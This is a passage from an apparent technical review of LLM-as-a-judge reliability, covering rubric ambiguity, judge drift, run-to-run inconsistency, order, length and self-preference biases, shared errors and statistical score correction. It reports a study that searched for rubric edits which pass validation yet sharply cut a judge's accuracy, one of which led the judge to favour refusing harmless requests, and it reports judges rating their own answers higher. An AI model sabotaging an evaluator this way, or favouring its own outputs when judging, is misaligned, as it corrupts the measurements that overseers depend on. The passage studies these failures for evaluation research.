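Even a rubric as simple as "gives three correct examples" does not settle whether an answer should pass if it gives four examples and one is wrong, or if it gives the same example three times in different words. The developer could change the rule to "three distinct examples", but would then have to decide whether a fall in interest rates and a fall in mortgage rates are distinct. Each new clause settles the case that prompted it, and perhaps many similar ones, but its own words will have unclear cases too. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* adds that the problem is much worse for abstract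 terms such as helpfulness or bias than for concrete ones such as vehicles.

Criteria that are clear separately can also be hard to combine. An emergency surgeon in Chopra and colleagues' study said that altered consciousness matters more after an alcohol overdose than after an injury, and that high blood pressure matters more if the patient is pregnant. Ten yes-or-no criteria can combine in 1,024 ways, and whoever writes the rubric will have considered only a few of them.

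A judge can even recognise a failure and still pass the response. In one case, a judge had instructions to look for false claims about a particular subject. It noted that the response discussed a different subject and so did not answer the question. It still passed the response because there were no claims about the right subject, and therefore no false ones, which satisfied the rubric's wording but not its purpose.

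A literal judge can be too lenient or too strict, depending on the rubric. If the rubric lists faults, the judge will pass outputs with faults that are not on the list. If it lists requirements, the judge may fail a good output that meets the need in some other way, much as a literal reading of Hart's rule would keep an ambulance out of the park. A developer therefore can't correct for literal reading by assuming that the true failure rate is always higher than the measured one.

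Courts deal with unclear cases partly through precedent, in which one decision guides later decisions on the same issue. A developer can do something similar by adding graded edge cases to the LLM judge's prompt, as two EvalGen participants suggested. These examples may work better than another abstract rule, but the LLM judge must still determine which precedent a new case resembles.

### Revisions can break verdicts that were right

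Changing a rubric to fix one verdict can alter others. *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) reports that rubric edits that passed validation reduced a judge's accuracy on other data. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiments in more detail. The researchers validated each rubric on one set of human preferences, the benchmark, and then applied it to a different set, the target. In the worst case, accuracy on the benchmark rose from 68.6% to 70.6%, while accuracy on the target fell by 27.9 percentage points, from 82.6% to 54.7%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

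Ding and colleagues found this rubric by searching for edits that would do damage. They had an LLM rewrite the rubric to correct the judge's mistakes, but they told it that some of the judge's correct verdicts on target data were mistakes. From the rubrics that passed validation, they chose the one with the lowest accuracy on a sample of target data. The result shows that validation can miss a very large change, but it doesn't show that such changes are common. Their comparison method, in which the LLM tried only to improve results on the benchmark, is a better guide to ordinary practice.

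| Benchmark and target | Ordinary tuning: benchmark | Ordinary tuning: target | Harmful edits: target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real user questions | +1.0 | −1.5 | −9.5 |
| Helpfulness, creative tasks | +1.0 | −0.9 | −4.6 |
| Harmlessness, first pair | +3.6 | +2.4 | −27.9 |
| Harmlessness, second pair | +1.3 | −4.7 | −7.1 |

The figures are changes in percentage points for the main judge, Qwen3-14B. Ordinary tuning reduced accuracy on the target in three of the four tests, by at most five points, and raised it in the fourth. These side effects were much smaller than the headline figure, but a developer who checked only the benchmark would have missed them.

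Reading the rubric does not reliably catch the problem either. In blind comparisons, both people and LLMs tended to prefer the harmful rubrics to the originals. One of these rubrics treated not engaging as the safest option, which sounds cautious but led the judge to favour refusals even of harmless requests. Validation on a second benchmark reduced the damage in three of the four tests but left the 27.9-point drop unchanged. Developers can best protect against this by rechecking old items after every edit and labelling some items from the setting where the judge will be used.

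### The outputs change too

A judge's agreement with people can fall even if nobody edits its rubric. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this "judge drift" when the cause is a change in the cases the judge receives. They had judges score a stream of 500 turns from online shopping conversations for problems such as bias and toxicity, and abruptly changed the mix of human scores after item 214. At intervals, they retuned the judges' prompts using the human scores collected so far.

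One method rewrote the rubric at each retuning. Its typical error was 58% lower than the untuned prompt's just before the change, but 12% higher just after it. Two more rounds of tuning brought its error to 25% below the untuned prompt's, less than half its earlier lead. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect that the rubric had become too specialised to the earlier cases, though they did not prove this.

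This did not happen with every method. One that added selected examples to the prompt and left the rubric unchanged kept a lead of about 40% before and after the change with a different judge model. It was less accurate than the rewritten rubrics before the change, so developers may have to choose between fitting current cases closely and handling new ones reliably. These results come from a single dataset, with only three runs per condition.

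Kleinkop and colleagues also tried retuning whenever recent errors became too large, instead of on a fixed schedule. With the best settings, this cut the rubric-rewriting method's average error from 0.53 to 0.47 points on a five-point scale. But the experiment supplied a human score for every item immediately. A developer who uses a judge to avoid human grading will have far fewer human scores and may notice the rise in errors much later.

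New AI models are a common source of unfamiliar outputs. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three base models and three training methods to train nine judges on answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. The answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. All nine judges were less accurate, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points, on answers from newer models that solved 42% to 50%. Every problem had a known solution, so human disagreement can't explain the drop.

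Unfamiliarity explains at least part of the loss, though the newer models' mistakes may also have been harder to spot. To separate the two explanations, Singh and colleagues trained a second set of judges on answers from the newer models and tested both sets on the same new answers. The second set did better in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On answers from the older models, it ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better, so it was not better in general.

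In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges also did worse, by up to 10.2 points, on questions that were not in their training data than on new answers to questions that were. These were fairly small models, with 8 billion to 24 billion parameters, specially trained as judges. A leading general-purpose model that works from a prompt may cope better, since it has not specialised in one set of answers, but Singh and colleagues did not test this.

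### Could a capable judge infer what the rubric's author meant?

Human graders don't need a rule for every case. A park keeper who understands why the rule against vehicles exists will let an ambulance in. If an LLM judge can reason the same way, an unanticipated case won't necessarily cause an error. The 74% figure is the chance that the developer's sample contains no example of a rare kind of case, and a good judge might still grade one correctly.

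This reply is convincing when the rubric's purpose makes the answer clear. Almost anyone who knew what the evaluation was for would have failed the response about the wrong subject, and the judge had already noticed the fault. A more capable model might have been enough, or an instruction to follow the rubric's purpose when its wording leads to an absurd result. However, a judge given that instruction may also depart from the wording when it shouldn't.

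The reply is weaker when the rubric's wording fits more than one intention. The two EvalGen participants who disagreed about "#Nike" had the same written rule, so no judge could have satisfied both just by interpreting it more intelligently. It would have needed examples of each person's grades. Sometimes there may be no intention to infer. The participants who moved from "all" to "most" may not have had a view about mixed outputs until they saw some. A judge could try to predict what they would decide, as a colleague might, but its accuracy would be limited by how predictable their decisions were. And if several ratings are reasonable (rating indeterminacy), the agreement ceiling applies to new cases as well as familiar ones.

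Legal interpretation includes deciding whether a term covers an unusual case, so tests of it give some evidence of how well models handle such questions. *Speaking of Language* (2026) discusses tests in which leading models' answers correlate to some degree with people's and depend less on the question's phrasing than smaller models' answers do. But even leading models sometimes give an implausible answer when they have to choose between yes and no.

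A direct test of the reply would compare the judge with people who are also new to the task:

1. Freeze the judge's model, prompt and rubric, then collect outputs that appear afterwards, including some from newer models.
2. Ask one group of people to pick out the edge cases without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. Have the person responsible for the rubric rule on each edge case.
4. Give the same rubric and examples to a second group of people, and compare how often they and the judge match those rulings.

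If the judge matched the rulings as often as the second group did, it would handle new cases as well as a person would, even if both fell well short of 100%. The two groups must be separate to avoid the selection effect that He and colleagues found with disputed code summaries.

None of the studies above makes this comparison, which would take a lot of human labor. Researchers would need roughly 600 to 900 edge cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 85% agreement. If one output in 100 is an edge case, people would have to read 60,000 to 90,000 outputs to find that many. They could read fewer by having the judge flag outputs on which it has low confidence, but they would then miss the edge cases that it got wrong with high confidence.

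## Why do judges still err when people agree and the criteria are clear?

LLM judges sometimes disagree with people even when people agree with each other and the criteria are clear. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) isolates these errors by using trivia, a task on which people almost always agree and the rubric leaves little open. Nine models answered 400 quiz questions, and 11 LLM judges marked each answer correct or incorrect, with the accepted answers in the prompt. Three people marked 1,200 of the same answers, and each matched the majority 98.5% of the time on average. On Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure of agreement much like Cohen's kappa, the people scored 0.96 and the best judge, Llama 3 70B, scored 0.88.

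About half of that gap comes from the comparison itself. Each person's vote helped decide the majority they were compared with, whereas the researchers compared the judges with one person's labels. If three people match their own majority 98.5% of the time, one of the three dissents on about 4.4% of answers. Any two of them then agree about 97% of the time, for a pi of roughly 0.92. The best judges of 2024 were still about four points below that, on a task that most adults would find easy to grade.

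Answers with too little detail were the hardest for judges to grade correctly. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of the under-specified ones, such as a list of Tudor monarchs with "Edward" where the key had "Edward VI". *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports the opposite tendency on legal questions. Two human graders had a kappa of 0.88, while the LLM judge agreed with human grades 88.3% of the time (kappa 0.74). The judge failed 15% of the answers that people accepted, sometimes because a correct answer was less specific than the official one, and passed only 3% of those that people rejected. LLM judges are therefore not consistently lenient or strict. A rubric that says how much detail is enough might remove many of these errors.

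Current models do well on similar tasks. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted factual answers into three categories and agreed with human annotators 90% to 93% of the time, with kappas from 0.82 to 0.88. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave 15 LLM judges 150 replies to multiple-choice questions, along with the correct answers. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the existing labels on 96.7% of the replies, and GPT-4.1 mini on 84.0%. On 172 easier items, every judge was right every time, apart from a few technical failures. Judges do worse when they have no answer to compare with. The recent models that He and colleagues tested also did worse than people, even on code summaries that people had scored unanimously.

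### Different verdicts on repeated runs

An LLM normally picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so a judge that rates two answers nearly equal may prefer one on the first run and the other on the second. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models three times each with identical prompts. On a test of whether summaries contradict their source articles, agreement between runs (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. On MT-Bench, even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time.

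Developers can take the majority verdict of several runs or turn the randomness off. Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that turning it off lowers accuracy, but in their results accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower than in an ordinary run. Developers who turn it off lose more by giving up voting, since the majority of three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than a single run. Voting helps only on items where the judge is right more often than wrong. The majority of three runs is correct 78% of the time if each run has a 70% chance of being correct, but only 35% of the time if that chance is 40%.

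A judge's verdicts can vary even with the randomness turned off. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, repeated each judgement ten times at "temperature zero", the setting that should always select the most probable word. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, verdicts flipped 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.7% for another judge. The likely cause, which Ayyagari did not test directly, is that cloud servers process requests in batches. Rounding differs slightly from one batch to the next, which can change a close verdict. Gemini's flips were concentrated on about one comparison in eight.

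Newer LLM judges are not clearly more consistent than older ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) gave seven LLM judges the same pairs of answers twice. On a varied set of user questions, five models from 2026 repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o repeated 96% and 95%. Even a perfectly consistent judge can often be wrong. The researchers also tested decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. One of these, Kev 4B, repeated every verdict but picked the better answer only 65% of the time.

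### Order, length and self-preference

Random variation partly averages out over many items, but a bias pushes verdicts in the same direction each time. The order in which a judge sees two answers can bias its verdict. LLMs tend to use information best when it is near the beginning or end of a prompt, and the way they process text gives extra weight to earlier positions.

To measure order bias, Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the answers and counted how many verdicts changed, beyond those that changed when they repeated the same prompt. The swap changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for the two older judges, and no more than 6% for any of the five 2026 judges. Li and colleagues found even less order bias in GPT-6 Astra, which changed its verdict on 1.5% of RewardBench pairs and 0.9% of JudgeBench pairs.

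These results don't extend to every judge or task. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between two summaries and could not call a tie. Swapping their order reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's. Both are older open-weight models, and many of the summaries may have been close in quality, which is when order influences a judge most.

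Order effects can also cancel out in an average. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%, and found differences ranging from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. But a judge that wrongly favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others can score close to zero. Jev, a decision model that Li and colleagues tested, chose the first answer on 48% of JudgeBench pairs, yet swapping the answers changed its verdict on 11% of them.

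The best remedy is to run the judge in both orders, then average its probabilities or record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judge calls but cancels any preference for a position. Telling the judge to ignore the order is not enough. All of Lukassen and colleagues' prompts did so, and every decision model still had an order bias.

The bias towards longer answers has changed direction. When Lukassen and colleagues padded an answer with extra words, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it, but all five 2026 judges penalised it and often rejected the better answer when it was the padded one. Some of this may be good judgement, since padding is a fault in writing, but the prompt told the judges to disregard length. Emotional language also swayed them. Across the tests that padded an answer or rewrote it in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the 2026 judges' average accuracy fell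 from 94–98% to 77–84%. GPT-4o's fell from 99% to 87%, so the newer judges lost at least as much.

Some of those changed verdicts may have been reasonable. Both answers in each pair were correct, and one was better only because it was clearer, an advantage that an emotional rewrite could remove. The researchers did not ask people to judge the rewritten answers. Li and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a test that varied only the style. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 91.8% when both answers had the same style to 90.1% when the worse one was more elaborate. Jev's fell from 85.4% to 76.6%.

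Some leaderboards statistically adjust their results for length, but Ayyagari notes that this changes the overall win rate, not individual verdicts. A developer can test how much style affects those verdicts by adding padding or an emotional tone to answers in pairs with a known winner. Lukassen and colleagues recommend trying each change on both the better and the worse answer. A judge that penalizes padding looks more accurate when only the worse answer is padded.

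Judges also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then each ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight showed this preference, including two whose answers usually came last, and hiding the models' names did not eliminate it. A model's error about a drug could lead it both to give a wrong answer and to mark that answer correct, even if it did not recognise the text as its own.

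A judge might rate its own model's answers highly because they really are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which examines whether judges favour models from their own family, describes two ways to separate real quality from bias. Researchers can adjust for the quality of each answer, or use questions with checkable solutions and look only at the verdicts that are wrong. Developers can avoid most of the problem by choosing a judge from a different family than the models it grades. This is harder when comparing all the leading models, because the strongest judges are usually among them.

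### Missing information

People who label answers often see documents that the judge never receives. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to say. Human annotators marked this as an error because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that received only the answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When the passages were added to its prompt, the same judge caught the mistake.

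A more capable judge can't fully solve this. Suppose 100 systems give that same reply, and it is right in 70 cases and wrong in 30, depending on the passages. A judge that sees only the reply can't tell the cases apart, so it can judge at most 70% of them correctly. A divided panel limits agreement in the same way, but here the developer can remove the limit by supplying the missing text.

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho asked three LLM judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, to decide whether a source supports a claim. Without the source, the judges' balanced accuracy (on which guessing scores 0.5) was between 0.57 and 0.59. With it, they scored between 0.78 and 0.80. Access to the source therefore mattered far more than the choice of judge.

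With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with all of it. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 points. A plausible but wrong document did much more harm, raising false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. Developers can reduce false complaints by stating the task's requirements and making the judge cite a numbered sentence for each complaint. These results are more reliable than the theory behind them, because only 32 of the 81 predictions the researchers tested met the standard they had set in advance.

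Giving the judge a reference answer can help or harm, depending on how many good answers exist. It helped on questions with a single answer. News summaries, however, can be good in many ways. Seeing the article improved the judge's precision (the share of its complaints that were justified), but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found a similar problem with short answers, where judges that had only a reference gave low scores to correct answers that the reference omitted.

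Judges can also be confidently wrong when they have no source or reference to check against. Li and colleagues tested Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 on 200 general responses that people had labeled for invented facts. The judges agreed with 54% to 56% of the labels, barely better than guessing. Their average confidence was between 91% and 96%, so a developer could not have used it to find the errors.

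### Answers that are hard to check

Even a judge with all the relevant text may have to solve the problem before grading the answer. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench in 2024 to test this. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 mini picked the correct answer 64.0% of the time, GPT-5.2 88.9%, and both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra 93.1%. Those scores may understate what the newer models can do, because most ran at low reasoning effort and all had to answer without a written explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.4% under these conditions but 96% in Norman and colleagues' test.

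Jev matches GPT-6 Astra when the evidence for a verdict is visible in the text. Both were right on at least 99% of pairs where one version of some code contained a visible bug. But Jev fell behind by 17 to 21 points when the judge had to trace what a program would do, and on logic puzzles it scored 68.4% against GPT-6 Astra's 95.9%. To check whether faulty labels caused the JudgeBench gap, a member of the research team reviewed the disputed items without seeing the labels or the verdicts. On the 69 pairs where the two judges differed, the reviewer sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 and with Jev on one, and could not decide the other 11.

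Developers can use a model that reasons for longer, or give the judge a verified solution to compare answers against. They can also use the expensive model only for difficult cases. Li and colleagues accepted Jev's verdict when its confidence was at least 90% and otherwise used GPT-6 Astra's. On 270 JudgeBench pairs, this combination scored 92.2%, compared with 81.3% for Jev alone and 93.0% for GPT-6 Astra alone. It sent 65% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra, so it cost only a third less than using GPT-6 Astra for every pair.

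Progress has been much slower on expert questions that have no solution to derive. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model matched the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so the model may have been guessing, but the gap from the human estimate is too large to be chance. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near 50% and a third scored lower. These differences are too small to show that judges got worse, but the rerun shows no sign of the improvement seen on JudgeBench. A proposal's value may depend on practical experience that neither the text nor a longer chain of reasoning provides.

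### Can several judges correct one another?

Several judges can outvote one another's mistakes only if those mistakes differ, and LLM judges often make the same ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the 84 ratings of essays, dialogues and other texts on which Jev was most confidently wrong. Three LLM judges from different companies gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies did so 95% of the time. The researchers also combined the judges' verdicts into juries, but no jury was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

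Where there were several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident "errors" were on items that had divided them, so the judges may sometimes have shared a defensible minority view. Unstated conventions may explain other errors. On essays by language learners, 36% of the human labels were in the top two levels of the scale, but no LLM judge used those levels more than about 4% of the time. The judges had the researchers' own version of the rubric, but not whatever else had guided the raters. Shared errors are not inevitable, though, since Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, matched the human labels on 51.0% of the essays, close to the raters' 51.4%.

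In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured how closely LLM judges agree with one another and with people. They used 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages, each scored by three people and five LLMs. They classed two of the three rubrics, linguistic acceptability and invented facts, as subjective. The third, task quality, covered whether an answer met requirements that a rater could verify. The first three columns of the table show the average correlations, and the last two are calculated from these.

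| Rubric | Two people | Two judges | One judge and one person | Average of very many similar judges and one person | Perfect judge and one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Invented facts | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

On the two subjective rubrics, judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. A developer who saw only the judges' scores could mistake this agreement for accuracy. On task quality, agreement between a judge and a person was 88% as high as agreement between two people. The best judge's scores were slightly closer to the average of two people's scores than the third person's were.

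The fourth column shows how far averaging could go. If judges correlate with one another at $r_{JJ}$ and with a person at $r_{JH}$, the average of $k$ judges correlates with that person at

$$\frac{r_{JH}}{\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r_{JJ}}{k}}}$$

assuming that all the judges' scores vary equally. As $k$ grows, this approaches $r_{JH}/\sqrt{r_{JJ}}$. For linguistic acceptability, averaging would raise the correlation from 0.21 to at most 0.35, about the level of one more person. A perfect judge, which gave every answer the average score of all possible raters, would reach 0.60. Averaging removes the noise that differs between judges and leaves the part they share. This matches Mukherjee and colleagues' own finding that groups of judges converge on the judges' shared view and not on the human one.

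Some of the five LLMs were older models, and a newer group might do better. A panel can still reduce random variation and offset one judge's preference for its own answers. But to find errors that all the judges make, a developer has to compare their verdicts with human labels or known answers.

### When the human label is wrong

Some disagreements with human evaluators are counted as the judge's errors even though the judge was right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got the right final answer on 49. Several of these correct answers were initially marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors, which the model had found. A judge that faithfully applied the original solutions would have marked those answers wrong too.

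Li and colleagues found a similar problem in HaluEval, a test of whether answers agree with supplied evidence. On 240 of its answers, GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the benchmark's label 32 times. A reviewer who saw neither the labels nor the judges' verdicts checked every answer where GPT-6 Astra or Jev had disagreed with the label. With the corrected labels, only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 32 disagreements remained, and its accuracy rose from 86.7% to 98.3%. A judge that matched all 240 original labels would have scored at most 88.3% against the corrected ones. The reviewer checked only 20 other answers, so some of the labels that both judges matched may also be wrong.

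A judge that copies every human label also copies the mistakes in those labels. If a share $e$ of pass-or-fail labels is wrong, a judge that is always correct will agree with only $1-e$ of them. To agree more often than that, a judge must repeat some of the errors. For example, if 3% of labels are wrong, a perfect judge agrees with 97% of them, and a judge that agrees with 99% must be wrong on at least 2% of items.

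A label isn't necessarily wrong because a judge disagrees with it, or even because several judges do, since judges often share errors. The disputed items need a fresh check by someone who doesn't know which verdict came from the judge, because a reviewer who reads the judge's fluent explanation first could be persuaded by it. Rechecking some items on which the judge and the label agree also helps, so that the corrections don't all favour the judge. These checks work when evidence can settle the question, but if the raters are reporting a preference, there may be no mistake to find.

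### Which errors shrink as models improve?

Judges have improved most in reducing order bias and in checking difficult answers, at least in leading models and on problems with a definite solution. Longer reasoning helps with such problems, and a developer can cancel the remaining order bias by having the judge compare the answers in both orders.

Judges have not become clearly more consistent between runs, and tone sways the 2026 models at least as much as it swayed GPT-4o. All eight medical judges showed self-preference, and more expensive models still repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors. On *TASTE*, newer models did no better than earlier ones. The penalty for padding is new, but it may partly reflect a legitimate preference for concise answers.

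A better model can't reliably make up for missing information, because it can't reliably infer what a document says without seeing it, but any developer who has the document can add it to the prompt. Better judges don't reduce errors in human labels either, so those errors account for a growing share of the disagreements as the judges' own mistakes become rarer.

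## Is near-complete agreement enough to score and rank models?

A judge can misgrade individual answers and still give a model the right score, because the score is an average and errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose people pass 800 of a model's 1,000 answers, and the judge disagrees with them on 50. If it wrongly passes 25 answers and wrongly fails 25, it also passes 800, and the score of 80% is right. If all 50 errors are wrongful fails, the model scores 75%. Raw agreement is 95% in both cases, so a developer can't tell from it how far off the score is.

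### Judge bias

Judge bias is the average difference between the judge's score and the human score for a given model. It depends on three quantities. The model's true score, $b$, is the share of its answers that people pass. The judge's true positive rate, or sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of those answers that the judge also passes. Its true negative rate, or specificity, $q_0$, is the share of the answers people fail that the judge also fails. Then

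$$\text{judge bias} = (1-b)(1-q_0) - b(1-q_1)$$

The first term is the share of all answers that the judge wrongly passes, and the second is the share it wrongly fails. When all 50 errors are wrongly failed answers, $q_0$ is 1 and $q_1$ is 750/800, so the bias is −0.05.

A bias that is the same for every model does no harm to a ranking. Nor does a judge with fixed error rates, even though its bias then varies with the true score. The judge's score is

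$$s = (1-q_0) + (q_0+q_1-1)\,b$$

which rises with $b$ whenever $q_0+q_1$ is above 1, so better models still get higher scores. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, prove that this guarantee holds for pass-or-fail grading but breaks down with three or more levels. Suppose one model earns a 2 out of 3 on every answer, while another earns a 1 on 60% of answers and a 3 on the rest, for an average of 1.8. A judge that recognises every 1 and every 3, but gives half of the 2s a 1, would score the first model 1.5 and the second 1.8. It reverses the order while holding both models to the same standard.

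With pass-or-fail grading, rankings go wrong when the judge's error rates differ between models, which can happen if the judge prefers its own answers or a certain style.

### How far can 95% agreement mislead?

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out the worst-case error in a judge's scores. If a judge agrees with people on a share $r$ of a model's answers, it makes errors on the other $1-r$. If those errors all go the same way, the model's score will be too high or too low by $1-r$. The judge could underrate one model and overrate another by that much, so it is certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$.

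At 95% agreement, that means a gap of more than ten points. Two models four points apart could easily change places:

| | True score | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0% | 5% | 75% |
| Model B | 76% | 5% | 0% | 81% |

Leading models often differ by only a few points. To guarantee the order of two models that are two points apart, the judge would need to agree with people on more than 99% of each model's answers.

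Few judges will err in such an unlucky pattern by chance, but one can arise when the judge is weaker than the models it grades. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each model's answers with its own, and its own answers are right on 84. Models A and B are both right on those 84. A is also right on 4 of the other 16 and B on 10, so their true scores are 88% and 94%. Because each question has only two possible answers, a model that gets one of those 16 wrong matches the judge. A does this 12 times and B 6 times, so the judge gives A 96% and B 90%. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking reverses completely whenever every model is right on all the questions that the judge gets right.

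The researchers illustrated this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were correct, as the key for marking Claude Sonnet and several fictitious improved versions of it, made by changing some of Claude's wrong answers to correct ones. GPT-4's key badly distorted the ranking. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, marked the top ten models on a public MMLU leaderboard from July 2024. Their order changed a great deal, though it was not fully reversed.

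These judges had no access to the correct answers. Giving a judge a verified answer key would avoid most of the problem, but a developer with the key to a multiple-choice test wouldn't need a judge. The result is more relevant to tasks where the judge has to determine whether an answer is right without a key.

### Correcting the scores with human labels

A developer can estimate the judge's bias from a small sample of answers that people have also graded, then correct for it. One method uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of good answers it passes) and specificity (the share of bad answers it fails). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If a model's true score is 50%, the judge correctly passes 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of its answers and wrongly passes 0.5 × 0.3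 = 15%, so the measured score is 60%. This judge overrates models whose true score is below 75% and underrates those above 75%. For example, a true score of 90% would be measured as 84%.

Solving the earlier equation for $b$ gives the correction:

$$\hat{b} = \frac{s+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Here, (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.5, which is the true score. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

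Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips the two error rates and estimates the bias directly:

$$\hat{b} = s_{\text{large}} + (h_{\text{small}} - s_{\text{small}})$$

Suppose the judge passes 60% of 10,000 answers ($s_{\text{large}}$). On 200 other answers that people also graded, the judge passes 62% ($s_{\text{small}}$) and the people pass 51% ($h_{\text{small}}$). The judge was 11 points too lenient on this sample, so the corrected score is $s_{\text{large}} - (s_{\text{small}} - h_{\text{small}})$, or 49%. A tuned version of this method, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

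Both methods remove the bias on average, but PPI is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity formula in large samples, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The table applies their variance formulas to Lee and colleagues' judge, assuming a true score of 50%, 200 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

| Method | Width of the 95% interval |
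|---|---|
| Human labels alone, without a judge | 14 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 18 points |
| PPI | 12 points |
| PPI++ | 11 points |

The sensitivity and specificity formula does worse here than ignoring the judge. It uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates, not to estimate the model's score directly. Lee and colleagues say that about 200 labels can bring the interval below ten points, but in that example the formula corrects a raw score of 30% to zero. The interval is narrow partly because a score can't be negative.

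Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays accurate even when the labelled sample contains, say, a larger share of good answers than the set the developer wants to score, provided that the judge's two error rates are the same in both. PPI can go wrong in that situation.

### Why correction saves few labels on the best models

How much a judge helps depends on the correlation, $\rho$, between its verdicts and the human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that even unlimited judge verdicts can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

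$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

For the judge in the table above, $\rho^2$ is 0.375. Combining the judge's scores with the 200 human labels can therefore give an estimate as precise as one from 320 human labels alone, and no unbiased correction method can make it more precise.

Their main theorem covers a judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades, as is usual when a developer tests a new leading model. If the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, and the judge can at most halve the number of human labels the developer needs, for example from 1,000 to 500.

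For example, if a model's true score is 90% and a judge agrees with people on 90% of its answers, the judge makes as many errors as the model does. If the judge's errors are all wrongful fails, half of the answers it fails are good, and using its verdicts makes each human label worth 1.8 labels without the judge. If they are all wrongful passes, the judge passes everything and adds no information. If they are evenly split, the judge's bias is zero, but each label is still worth only 1.25, because the developer has to use human labels to find out that the bias is zero.

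The benefit grows quickly as agreement approaches 100%. The last column below is for the same model and a judge whose errors are evenly split.

| Raw agreement | Gap needed to guarantee the right order without correction | Human labels needed, with PPI++, to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | More than 40 points | 988 |
| 90% | More than 20 points | 802 |
| 95% | More than 10 points | 478 |
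| 99% | More than 2 points | 108 |

Near-complete agreement is much more useful than high agreement, because moving from 95% to 99% cuts the human labelling a developer needs by more than three quarters. Even at 99%, the developer still needs some human labels.

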